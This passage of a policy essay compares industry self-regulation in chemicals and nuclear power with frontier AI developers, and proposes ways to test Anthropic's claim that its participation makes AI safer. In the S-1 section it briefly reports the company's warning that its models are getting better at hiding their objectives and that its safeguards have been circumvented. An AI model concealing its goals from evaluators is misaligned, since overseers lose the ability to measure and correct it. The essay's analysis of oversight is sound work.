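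King and Lenox tested the programme on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, using the reports of toxic releases that American law required from 1987 to 1996. Their method had four steps:

1. Weight each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.
2. Predict each plant's emissions from its size and the type of chemicals it makes.
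3. Score the plant by how far its actual emissions are above or below the prediction.
4. Compare how fast the scores of members and non-members improve.

Members polluted more than expected for their size and products, and they improved more slowly than non-members. Total emissions showed a similar pattern. After 1990, companies outside the programme sped up their annual reductions by about 11 percentage points, and members by only about 2.

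When a second analysis allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. King and Lenox therefore hesitated to say that membership made companies worse, but were more confident that it did not make them improve faster. They also suggested that the programme may have helped mostly by drawing attention to the companies outside it, in which case members raised other companies' standards more than their own. But the whole industry was getting cleaner. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

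### Allowing for who joins

Companies choose whether to join such a programme, so comparing members with non-members can mislead. If companies join because they are struggling to cut pollution, members will look bad even if the programme is useful. If companies join when they already plan to cut pollution, the programme will appear to have caused cuts that would have happened anyway. King and Lenox's second analysis removes constant differences between companies, but it can measure the programme's effect only from the few that joined or left between 1990 and 1996.

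Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to solve this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. Suppose regulators in New Jersey force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because some of the work is already done. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. The researchers used conditions at a company's other plants to predict membership, so that they could estimate the effect of membership itself on pollution.

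The final version of their study, published in 2013, covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year on average, so this was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress.

The method fails if events at one plant directly affect another. The programme would look better than it was if Dow copied its New Jersey improvements in Louisiana, and worse if Dow moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since an earlier draft found that air pollution relative to plant size increased by only 7% to 9%, and only in some of its calculations. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

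For accidents, however, the same two researchers estimated that membership prevented about 3 a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66. Even the lower figure suggests that Responsible Care prevented some accidents.

One explanation is that an explosion at any plant could damage every company's reputation, while a slow reduction in routine emissions attracted little notice. King and Lenox point out that the industry was protecting its reputation rather than the air and water. Each company also has its own reason to prevent explosions, because one could destroy its plant.

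### Outside certification

The industry responded to its critics by replacing the programme's old codes with a management system and, from 2005, requiring outside auditors to certify that members were following the programme. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in the reform.

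Two studies tested certification by comparing how members and non-members changed after it became compulsory. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) followed 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

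These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they count against the idea that outside audits are enough. Auditors can confirm that a company has a management system without establishing that it pollutes less. King lists impartial checks as one feature of effective programmes, along with an outside threat, such as government regulation or pressure from campaign groups, that gives members a reason to act on what the auditors find.

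### How the nuclear industry inspects itself

On 28 March 1979 one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nine months later the American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) gives the fullest description of how INPO works and considers it as a model for the oil industry.

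At that time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each team had about 20 people, of whom roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched how people worked and checked equipment. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

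INPO then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Every year its president met the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it immediately. A 5, which no plant had received since the late 1980s, meant a shutdown. At the dinner for all the conference guests, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

Grades also affected insurance costs. The utilities' mutual insurer could see them, and it charged better plants lower premiums. It required every customer to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight.

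The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did its own inspections and met INPO four times a year. INPO told the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. From 1984 INPO's inspectors reported bad practices at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO was not satisfied with the utility's response, and its concerns led the NRC to order a shutdown. When the utility submitted a plan to restart the plant, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO had no legal power to close Peach Bottom, but the utility could not ignore INPO because the NRC might act on its findings.

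### How much INPO explains

American nuclear plants became much safer by several measures. By 2011 they had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns a year, and what the oil spill commission calls "collective radiation accident rates" had fallen to a sixth of their 1980s level. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, says that nearly 70% of the stations INPO monitors need only its lowest level of attention. Over the ten years from 2020, INPO wants to halve the number of events that could lead to something more serious, and Place says the industry has beaten every annual target so far. These are INPO's own measures, and it has an interest in showing progress.

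In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees attributes the change largely to self-regulation. Before Three Mile Island, each utility had operated in isolation. Afterwards, the utilities realised that they could all lose public support if the worst-run plant had an accident, so good operators had a selfish reason to put pressure on bad ones. Rees also emphasises the role of the NRC, which he calls the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

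INPO's effect is harder to measure than Responsible Care's, because the whole industry joined at about the same time and left no non-members for comparison. The NRC had also come under pressure to tighten its rules after the accident, since the presidential inquiry recommended both stricter regulation and better self-policing. Some of the improvement would therefore probably have happened without INPO. But the NRC rarely dealt with issues like how a utility's headquarters managed its plants, and the Peach Bottom case suggests that INPO sometimes made regulation work better.

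Electricity market reform is another possible cause. From the late 1990s many states let plants sell power at market prices instead of setting rates that covered their costs. Owners then lost revenue whenever a reactor stopped, which gave them a stronger incentive to prevent unplanned shutdowns. Reform came too late to explain what happened at Peach Bottom, but it could explain much of the later improvement in reliability. It might also have given owners a reason to delay expensive maintenance, though INPO's inspections would have discouraged such delays. All three causes probably contributed, and the evidence doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

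Market reform also weakens one explanation for INPO's success. King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between utilities, which made it easier for them to help each other. INPO survived after many utilities began competing to sell power, so an industry may be able to inspect itself even when its members compete. But setting up the inspections may be much easier before the competition starts.

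### How frontier developers compare

| | Responsible Care before certification | INPO | Frontier developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | About 1,500 in the industry, of which 130 to 160 were members | 26 utilities, all members | Few, but not all in one body |
| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves | Peers and full-time inspectors, every two years | Some companies admit outside evaluators, on differing terms |
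| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Pressure from other chief executives, higher premiums, referral to the regulator | No common sanctions; fines under some laws |
| Exposure to one company's failure | High for disasters, low for routine pollution | High | Uncertain |
| Government's role | Rules on pollution and safety, but no enforcement of the codes | An inspector that can close a plant | Mostly disclosure rules in the United States |

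Frontier developers' main advantage is that there are few of them. Their chief executives can meet in one room, as the utilities' do, and it would be hard for any of them to escape the others' notice. They also have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year.

The Frontier Model Forum's three mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance research, and to help companies and others share information. Its *Publications* include reports on testing models, a March 2025 agreement on sharing information about threats, and a May 2026 paper on reporting incidents. This work could spread useful methods to companies that want them, but none of the mandates covers inspecting, grading or punishing members. A lack of grades in the publications would be weak evidence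 that the Forum doesn't grade its members, because the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) doesn't publish its grades either.

The Forum's leadership also differs from INPO's. The utilities' chief executives sit on INPO's board. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists a board of six, at least four of whom work on policy or public affairs for their companies. They can't order a colleague to delay a model. Ellis, a former head of INPO, puts chief executives' engagement first in his list of what makes the nuclear system work.

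New members of the Forum have to show a track record of safety through documents, review processes and research. This could keep out the least careful developers, but then the Forum would have no influence over them. Nobody from xAI or any Chinese developer sits on its board. INPO, by contrast, could pressure the worst plant in the country because that plant was a member and needed insurance.

It is harder to judge how much frontier developers would suffer from each other's failures. Several companies' leaders endorsed embedded evaluators after the Hugging Face breach, which suggests they saw a shared problem. But OpenAI and Anthropic both released record-setting models about four months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, whereas Three Mile Island stopped the American nuclear industry from expanding for three decades. A small accident at one AI company might even win customers for its rivals.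 A large enough accident might threaten them all, but it could also do irreversible damage before they had time to found anything like INPO.

AI companies would also find peer inspection riskier than nuclear operators do. Nuclear plants use a small number of well-known designs, so a visiting engineer learns little that would help a competitor. An OpenAI researcher who spent two weeks inside Anthropic could learn how to build a better model. INPO now has a milder version of this problem with companies developing new reactors, and Place told Gallier that INPO is negotiating non-disclosure agreements with some of them so that they can talk. Using independent evaluators avoids part of the problem but loses the pressure that comes from one chief executive judging another's company.

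Frontier developers also lack a regulator like the NRC. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes how laws identify the most capable models by the computing used to train them. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York. Neither state's law gives an agency the power to inspect developers routinely and shut them down. An industry body that found a serious problem would therefore have no comparable regulator to refer it to.

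In September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a stronger body than the Forum. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says they would model it on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. FINRA can inspect, fine and expel its members, largely because federal law requires most brokers to join and a government agency supervises it. If developers copied its rules without that legal backing, a company that disliked an inspector's findings could leave. Antitrust law might also stop competitors from punishing each other, a problem that King and Lenox say limited the chemical association.

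It also matters who runs such a body. The American Petroleum Institute lobbied for oil companies while writing safety standards for them, and an industry representative told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". The commission wanted any new safety institute to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute. The Frontier Model Forum also comments on proposed government policies, but that doesn't show it has weakened any standards.

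### Private grades and public evidence

INPO's secrecy probably helped it. Utilities could admit problems to inspectors without alarming the public or giving opponents material for a lawsuit, and executives could question each other frankly. But it also means outsiders have to trust the result. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants with too little rigour and has questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Because the grades are secret, outsiders can't settle this by comparing them with what later happened at each plant.

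Responsible Care, by contrast, had weak internal checks, but the government published every large plant's toxic releases. Researchers with no access to the companies could therefore discover that members were not improving faster than non-members. Membership alone would have misled the public, because it made careful and careless companies look alike.

A frontier developer that helped to create a private grading system might greatly raise its rivals' standards, but it could not prove this with secret grades. The public would need other evidence, such as standardised incident reports that every developer had to file. Publishing the grades would be simpler, but companies might then tell the inspectors less.

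## How the claims could be stated so that evidence could refute them

Incident reports and inspection grades would be more useful for judging a developer's claim that its participation makes the outcome safer if the developer had predicted what they would show. Developers rarely do this. If rivals copy one of Anthropic's practices, its supporters can say the race to the top worked. If rivals don't, supporters can say the field is full of careless companies and needs Anthropic all the more. Because supporters can cite either result as a reason to take part, neither can test whether taking part makes the outcome safer.

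Critics can also make their claims impossible to refute, for example by calling it marketing when Anthropic gives up revenue for safety and reckless when it doesn't. Someone who thinks Anthropic makes the world more dangerous should also be able to name a result that would change their mind.

In the October reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei describes the strategy as showing that responsible development is possible, so that "we can raise the bar for the entire industry". To make this testable, Anthropic would have to name a practice and predict who will copy it. One candidate is its rule of waiting 14 days before a new model does research on improving later ones. The figures and dates below are invented.

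| What the claim has to name | Example |
|---|---|
| The practice | Waiting at least 14 days before a new model does research on improving later models |
| The rivals | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta |
| The date | 31 December 2027 |
| The size of the change | At least two of the three adopt the rule, and an outside evaluator confirms that they follow it |
| The expected result without Anthropic | None of the three adopts it |
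| The result that counts against the claim | Fewer than two adopt it |

The expected result without Anthropic is the hardest entry to fill in. If OpenAI was already planning a similar wait, "none" is the wrong entry, and two adoptions are weaker evidence of Anthropic's influence. Anthropic would have to defend its figure before knowing the result. It should also agree that the prediction is void if a government requires the wait before the deadline.

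OpenAI argues that releasing models step by step helps society adapt. To make this argument testable, it would have to say which harm should be smaller, by how much and by when, and what it expects would happen if it released models less often.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

One way to estimate a developer's influence is to compare companies that its action should affect with companies that it shouldn't, before and after the action. Suppose Anthropic publishes a new method of protecting models from theft, and assessors score six other developers' security from 0 to 100. Three of them compete with Anthropic for staff, and their average score rises from 20 to 45. The other three don't, and theirs rises from 15 to 30. The estimated effect is:

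(45 − 20) − (30 − 15) = 10 points

Subtracting the second group's improvement removes the effect of anything that influenced all six companies equally, such as a new law. But the method assumes both groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount, which is doubtful if Anthropic's closest rivals are also the companies governments watch most.

The small number of companies is another problem. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so Anthropic's three closest rivals would have a one in 20 chance of improving the most by luck alone. Zhu had the same problem when comparing two styles of changelog. Their rates of undisclosed changes differed by eight percentage points, but eight revisions were too few to distinguish this from chance.

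Process tracing examines a single case closely instead. Suppose Google adopts a 14-day wait and Anthropic says its own rule was the reason. That claim can be true only if Google's managers knew about Anthropic's rule before they decided. Political scientists call this a hoop test, because failing it refutes the claim but passing it adds little support. Here the claim would pass easily, since people across the industry read Anthropic's announcements.

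If a memo showed that Google's managers adopted the wait because recruits kept mentioning Anthropic's, it would be a "smoking gun", evidence that is nearly sufficient to establish the claim. Not finding such a memo would barely weaken the claim, because managers often don't write down their reasons. Such documents sometimes become public, as OpenAI's early emails did through Musk's lawsuit, but usually years later.

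Forecasts registered in advance can test these claims without access to anyone's files. Suppose Anthropic is deciding whether to delay a model. An employee forecasts a 60% chance that OpenAI will delay its next model if Anthropic delays, and 15% if it doesn't. A sceptic says 25% and 20%. Anthropic delays and OpenAI does not. A common penalty is the square of the forecast's error, which is 0.36 for the employee (0.60²) and about 0.06 for the sceptic (0.25²). One result could be luck, but a consistent difference over twenty decisions would be evidence that one of them forecasts better.

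Each decision tests only one of a forecaster's two numbers, so the set of decisions has to include some where Anthropic did not act. The gap between the numbers also reflects more than Anthropic's influence, because Anthropic is more likely to delay when new models look dangerous, and that danger would give OpenAI its own reason to delay. Forecasters can reduce this problem by making their forecasts after they see the safety tests but before Anthropic decides.

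Carbon offsets show what can go wrong when the people who claim a benefit also estimate the baseline. A project that protects a forest can sell credits for the emissions it prevents, but the reductions have to be *additional*, meaning that they would not have happened without the money from the credits. Project developers therefore estimate the baseline, which is how much forest would otherwise disappear. The higher their estimate, the more credits they can sell, and buyers who want cheap credits have little reason to object.

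Thales West and colleagues (2023) tested such predictions in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*. They compared 26 projects in six countries with weighted mixes of similar unprotected areas. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. For the 18 projects with enough public data, only about 6% of the expected credits corresponded to additional emission reductions. Verra, the main certifier of such projects, disputed the choice of comparison areas.

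A frontier developer has a similar incentive to exaggerate how careless the field would be without it. Someone else should therefore set that baseline, and the developer should get credit only for improvements beyond it. For example, the White House has asked six companies to hire outside auditors by 31 December. If OpenAI does so, Anthropic's pledge to admit embedded evaluators deserves credit only for any access beyond what the government asked for.

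### What to measure

Different indicators are needed for different parts of the participation claim, and companies could manipulate all of them.

| Indicator | Who holds the data | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| How long rivals take to match a practice, and how fully they match it | The public, for announcements; developers and embedded evaluators, for what happens inside | Promoting practices that rivals were about to adopt anyway; promising quickly and delivering little |
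| Whether policy revisions strengthen or weaken commitments | Anyone who has kept every version | Adding many trivial commitments; moving important ones to another document |
| Months of capability lead gained or given up | Benchmark organisations, for released models; developers, for internal ones | Delaying sales of a model while using it for research; tuning models to benchmarks |
| Terms that a replacement supplier accepts | The supplier and the customer | Publishing only the favourable clauses |
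| Reasons candidates give for declining job offers | Candidates and recruiters | Suggesting the desired answer |

Measuring how long rivals take to match a practice is misleading without also measuring how fully they match it. OpenAI matched Anthropic's evaluator pledge in a day if promises count and in 65 days if signed agreements count, but it has not yet matched it if the standard is access close to an employee's.

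Policy revisions have the best public data, because Zhu released every version the study could find, along with the coding. Outsiders need such an archive because companies had changed the text of nine files while keeping the same web address or version label. Anthropic's second framework, which Calvin criticised as weaker, has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three from its website, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

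Developers can solve most of the problem of undisclosed changes by publishing a marked-up copy of each revised policy. Zhu traced all 61 commitments through one small revision of Anthropic's main policy and found five material changes, all visible in the marked-up copy. By a strict standard of disclosure, Anthropic's written accounts alone did not disclose two of the five. California requires developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing a framework, but it does not require them to list the changes.

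The hiring data would be the most direct test of Amodei's theory, but he has asked recruits to mention Anthropic's responsible practices, and rivals' records of why candidates turned them down would partly reflect those requests. An independent organisation could run a better survey by asking candidates for their reasons before they accepted an offer, without suggesting any. The survey would have to include people who turned Anthropic down.

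To check the other two indicators, outsiders need help from people with access. Embedded evaluators could record when a developer first had a model of a given capability, which would show whether a delayed release also delayed research. Legislators could ask to see the terms of classified contracts.

### Commitments that follow from the theory

If a developer takes part because it believes this lowers the total risk, it should stop, or at least slow down, when it finds that taking part raises it. Safety frameworks don't cover this because they mostly concern how dangerous a model is, not how the company affects everyone else. Anthropic could, for example, commit to not training a larger model for six months if two successive outside reviews find that it has lengthened its lead while no major rival has adopted any of the practices it named.

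This condition is seriously flawed because it gives a rival that wants Anthropic to stop a reason not to copy its practices. Conditions based on Anthropic's own behaviour, such as how far it pushes the frontier, are harder for rivals to exploit. A milder penalty is also harder to exploit, such as Anthropic no longer using the race to the top as an argument in recruitment and lobbying.

Conditions that lapse whenever a rival is close don't have this flaw, but they do little to restrain a race. After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, described how looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies more reason to loosen them further (*Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*).

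Outside reviewers could also estimate the developer's net effect. METR has assessed how dangerous Anthropic's models are and how fast they are improving, but neither assessment compares the world with and without Anthropic. Reviewers who made that comparison would have to publish a range of estimates and the assumptions behind them. Anthropic shouldn't choose the reviewers alone, and at least one reviewer should be someone who thinks the company does net harm.

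Developers should also publish their failures. If Anthropic promoted twenty practices and rivals adopted four, listing only the four would make its influence look greater than it was. Medical researchers register trials in advance partly so that unsuccessful ones can't disappear from the record.

Anthropic could publish all this in a report it already has to produce. Because it is a public benefit corporation, Delaware law requires it to report to stockholders on its public purpose at least every two years. The report has to include the board's objectives, the standards the board uses to measure progress, and factual information about how well the company has met those objectives. But the board chooses the standards, and the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the results.

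### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public share offering. The cover page gives the company's public purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The company has to balance this purpose against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of others it affects. The purpose does not mention rivals or what would happen without Anthropic, so it would be hard to show that the company had failed to achieve it.

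The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, but a special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, any stopping condition would depend partly on the consent of the founders and employees it was meant to stop.

Anthropic is much more specific about risk. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them (ABC News (2026), *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*). It also warns that its models are getting better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result"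 (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Embedded evaluators could check each year whether that ability had declined. A developer that could no longer tell whether its models were safe would have a weaker claim to be the careful entrant.

Mowshowitz thinks the filing still plays down the danger. He notes that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, as concerns that "have been raised". He also reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. On his reading, the company will let in embedded evaluators whatever others do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

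Amodei gave a different impression on 19 November, the first day of trading, when he compared AI progress to a car that used to go at 60 miles an hour and can now go at 200 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). He said Anthropic had decided to drive at perhaps 90 and use the rest of its capacity to build the model in the right way. He was speaking loosely, but a published target of 1.5 times the old pace, the ratio of 90 to 60, would be testable. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent pace was too imprecise to show whether the company was meeting such a target.

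#### What securities law adds

American law makes a company liable, even for an honest mistake, if the final version of its registration statement misstates an important fact or omits a fact needed to keep it from misleading investors. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they checked carefully. Factual claims in such a filing therefore deserve more trust than the same claims in a chief executive's essay, although the Securities and Exchange Commission does not vouch for them.

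The law constrains claims about the mission much less. Courts generally treat vague optimism as sales talk that no reasonable investor relies on. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it turns out wrong, though it can mislead if the company omits important facts about the basis for it. Warnings also protect a company, since investors can't easily complain about a risk it told them to expect. A long list of dangers is therefore weak evidence that a company is committed to its mission, because a company interested only in profit would also have good legal reasons to write one.

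The law also protects people who buy the shares, and what they can recover depends on how much the price falls. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. That document would be a good place for a testable claim that the company's participation makes the outcome safer.

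Fear of lawsuits might make a company reluctant to publish precise predictions. Federal law generally protects listed companies' forward-looking statements if they come with meaningful warnings, but this protection excludes statements made in an initial public offering. Anthropic therefore has less legal reason to be vague now than in October.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before trading began, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors and employees while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". The statement concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

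About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). They included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and Nate Soares, who wants development to halt. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) points out that people who want AI built as fast as possible signed too. At least one signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

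Several of the accusations are easy to check. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports the claim about self-improving AI. Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but "quietly" is only partly fair, because the company announced the end of its pause commitment but did not identify many smaller changes. It is harder to establish whether its lobbying was self-serving, because the leaked draft bill would have made it difficult for the government to block any developer's models, not just Anthropic's.

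Even if all the accusations are true, they don't refute the claim that Anthropic's participation makes the outcome safer, because an unsafe company can still lower the total risk if it displaces something worse. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the statement as a challenge to Anthropic's safety branding, which is a narrower target. To challenge the participation claim as well, the signatories would have to say how the rest of the field would behave without Anthropic. They would struggle to agree on that, because some of them want to stop AI and others want to speed it up.

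Anthropic had answered similar criticism in September, after Coxon resigned, by saying it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). The day after the statement appeared, Amodei said at the Nasdaq exchange that an obsession with safety had been "built into Anthropic's DNA from the start" (NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). Both remarks describe Anthropic's caution, so they don't establish its net effect either. The dispute didn't seem to deter investors. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, and the company ended its first day worth $1.75 trillion.

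### Testing a claim about a single history

Nobody can rerun the 2020s without Anthropic, so no test can prove whether its participation made the outcome safer. A partial test can still change how confident people should be in that claim.

Take the prediction that at least two of three rivals will adopt the 14-day wait. Suppose an observer starts out 50% confident that the race to the top works. They think the prediction has a 60% chance of coming true if it works, and a 20% chance if it doesn't, because rivals might adopt the wait for other reasons. If the prediction comes true, their confidence should become:

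(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%

If it fails, their confidence should fall to (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 33%.

A race to the top could mean that the careful entrant lowers total risk instead of raising it. In the invented example at the start, the total was 0.240 without the entrant and 0.248 with it, once everyone hurried. Suppose a working race to the top cuts each rival's risk by 0.02. The rivals have a combined 70% chance of building the decisive system, so the total falls by 0.014 to 0.234, which is lower than it was without the entrant.

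| | Confidence that the race to the top works | Expected total risk with the entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 50% | 0.241 |
| At least two rivals adopt the wait | 75% | 0.238 |
| Fewer than two adopt it | 33% | 0.243 |

The entrant is worth having only if the observer is more than 57% confident (0.008/0.014). The entrant looks slightly harmful before the test, but a success would make it look beneficial. A failure would make it look more harmful.

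The same calculation shows that the two outcomes cannot both count as support. The observer gives the prediction a 40% chance of coming true, so their expected confidence after seeing the result is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33% ≈ 50%, the same as before. If one result would raise their confidence, the other must lower it. A supporter who would become more confident whether or not rivals copied Anthropic is making an arithmetic mistake, as is a critic who would become less confident either way.

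People will disagree about the 60% and the 20%, so they should write down their own figures before they know the result. Someone who gives the same figure for both thinks the test is uninformative and should propose a better one. Suppose also that an incriminating memo of the kind described earlier has a 20% chance of surfacing if the race to the top works and a 2% chance if it doesn't. After a successful prediction, finding such a memo would raise confidence from 75% to 97%, while not finding one would lower it only to 71%. This treats the memo and the prediction as independent evidence. If the memo only explained why the same two rivals had adopted the wait, the observer would need to estimate its chances given those adoptions.
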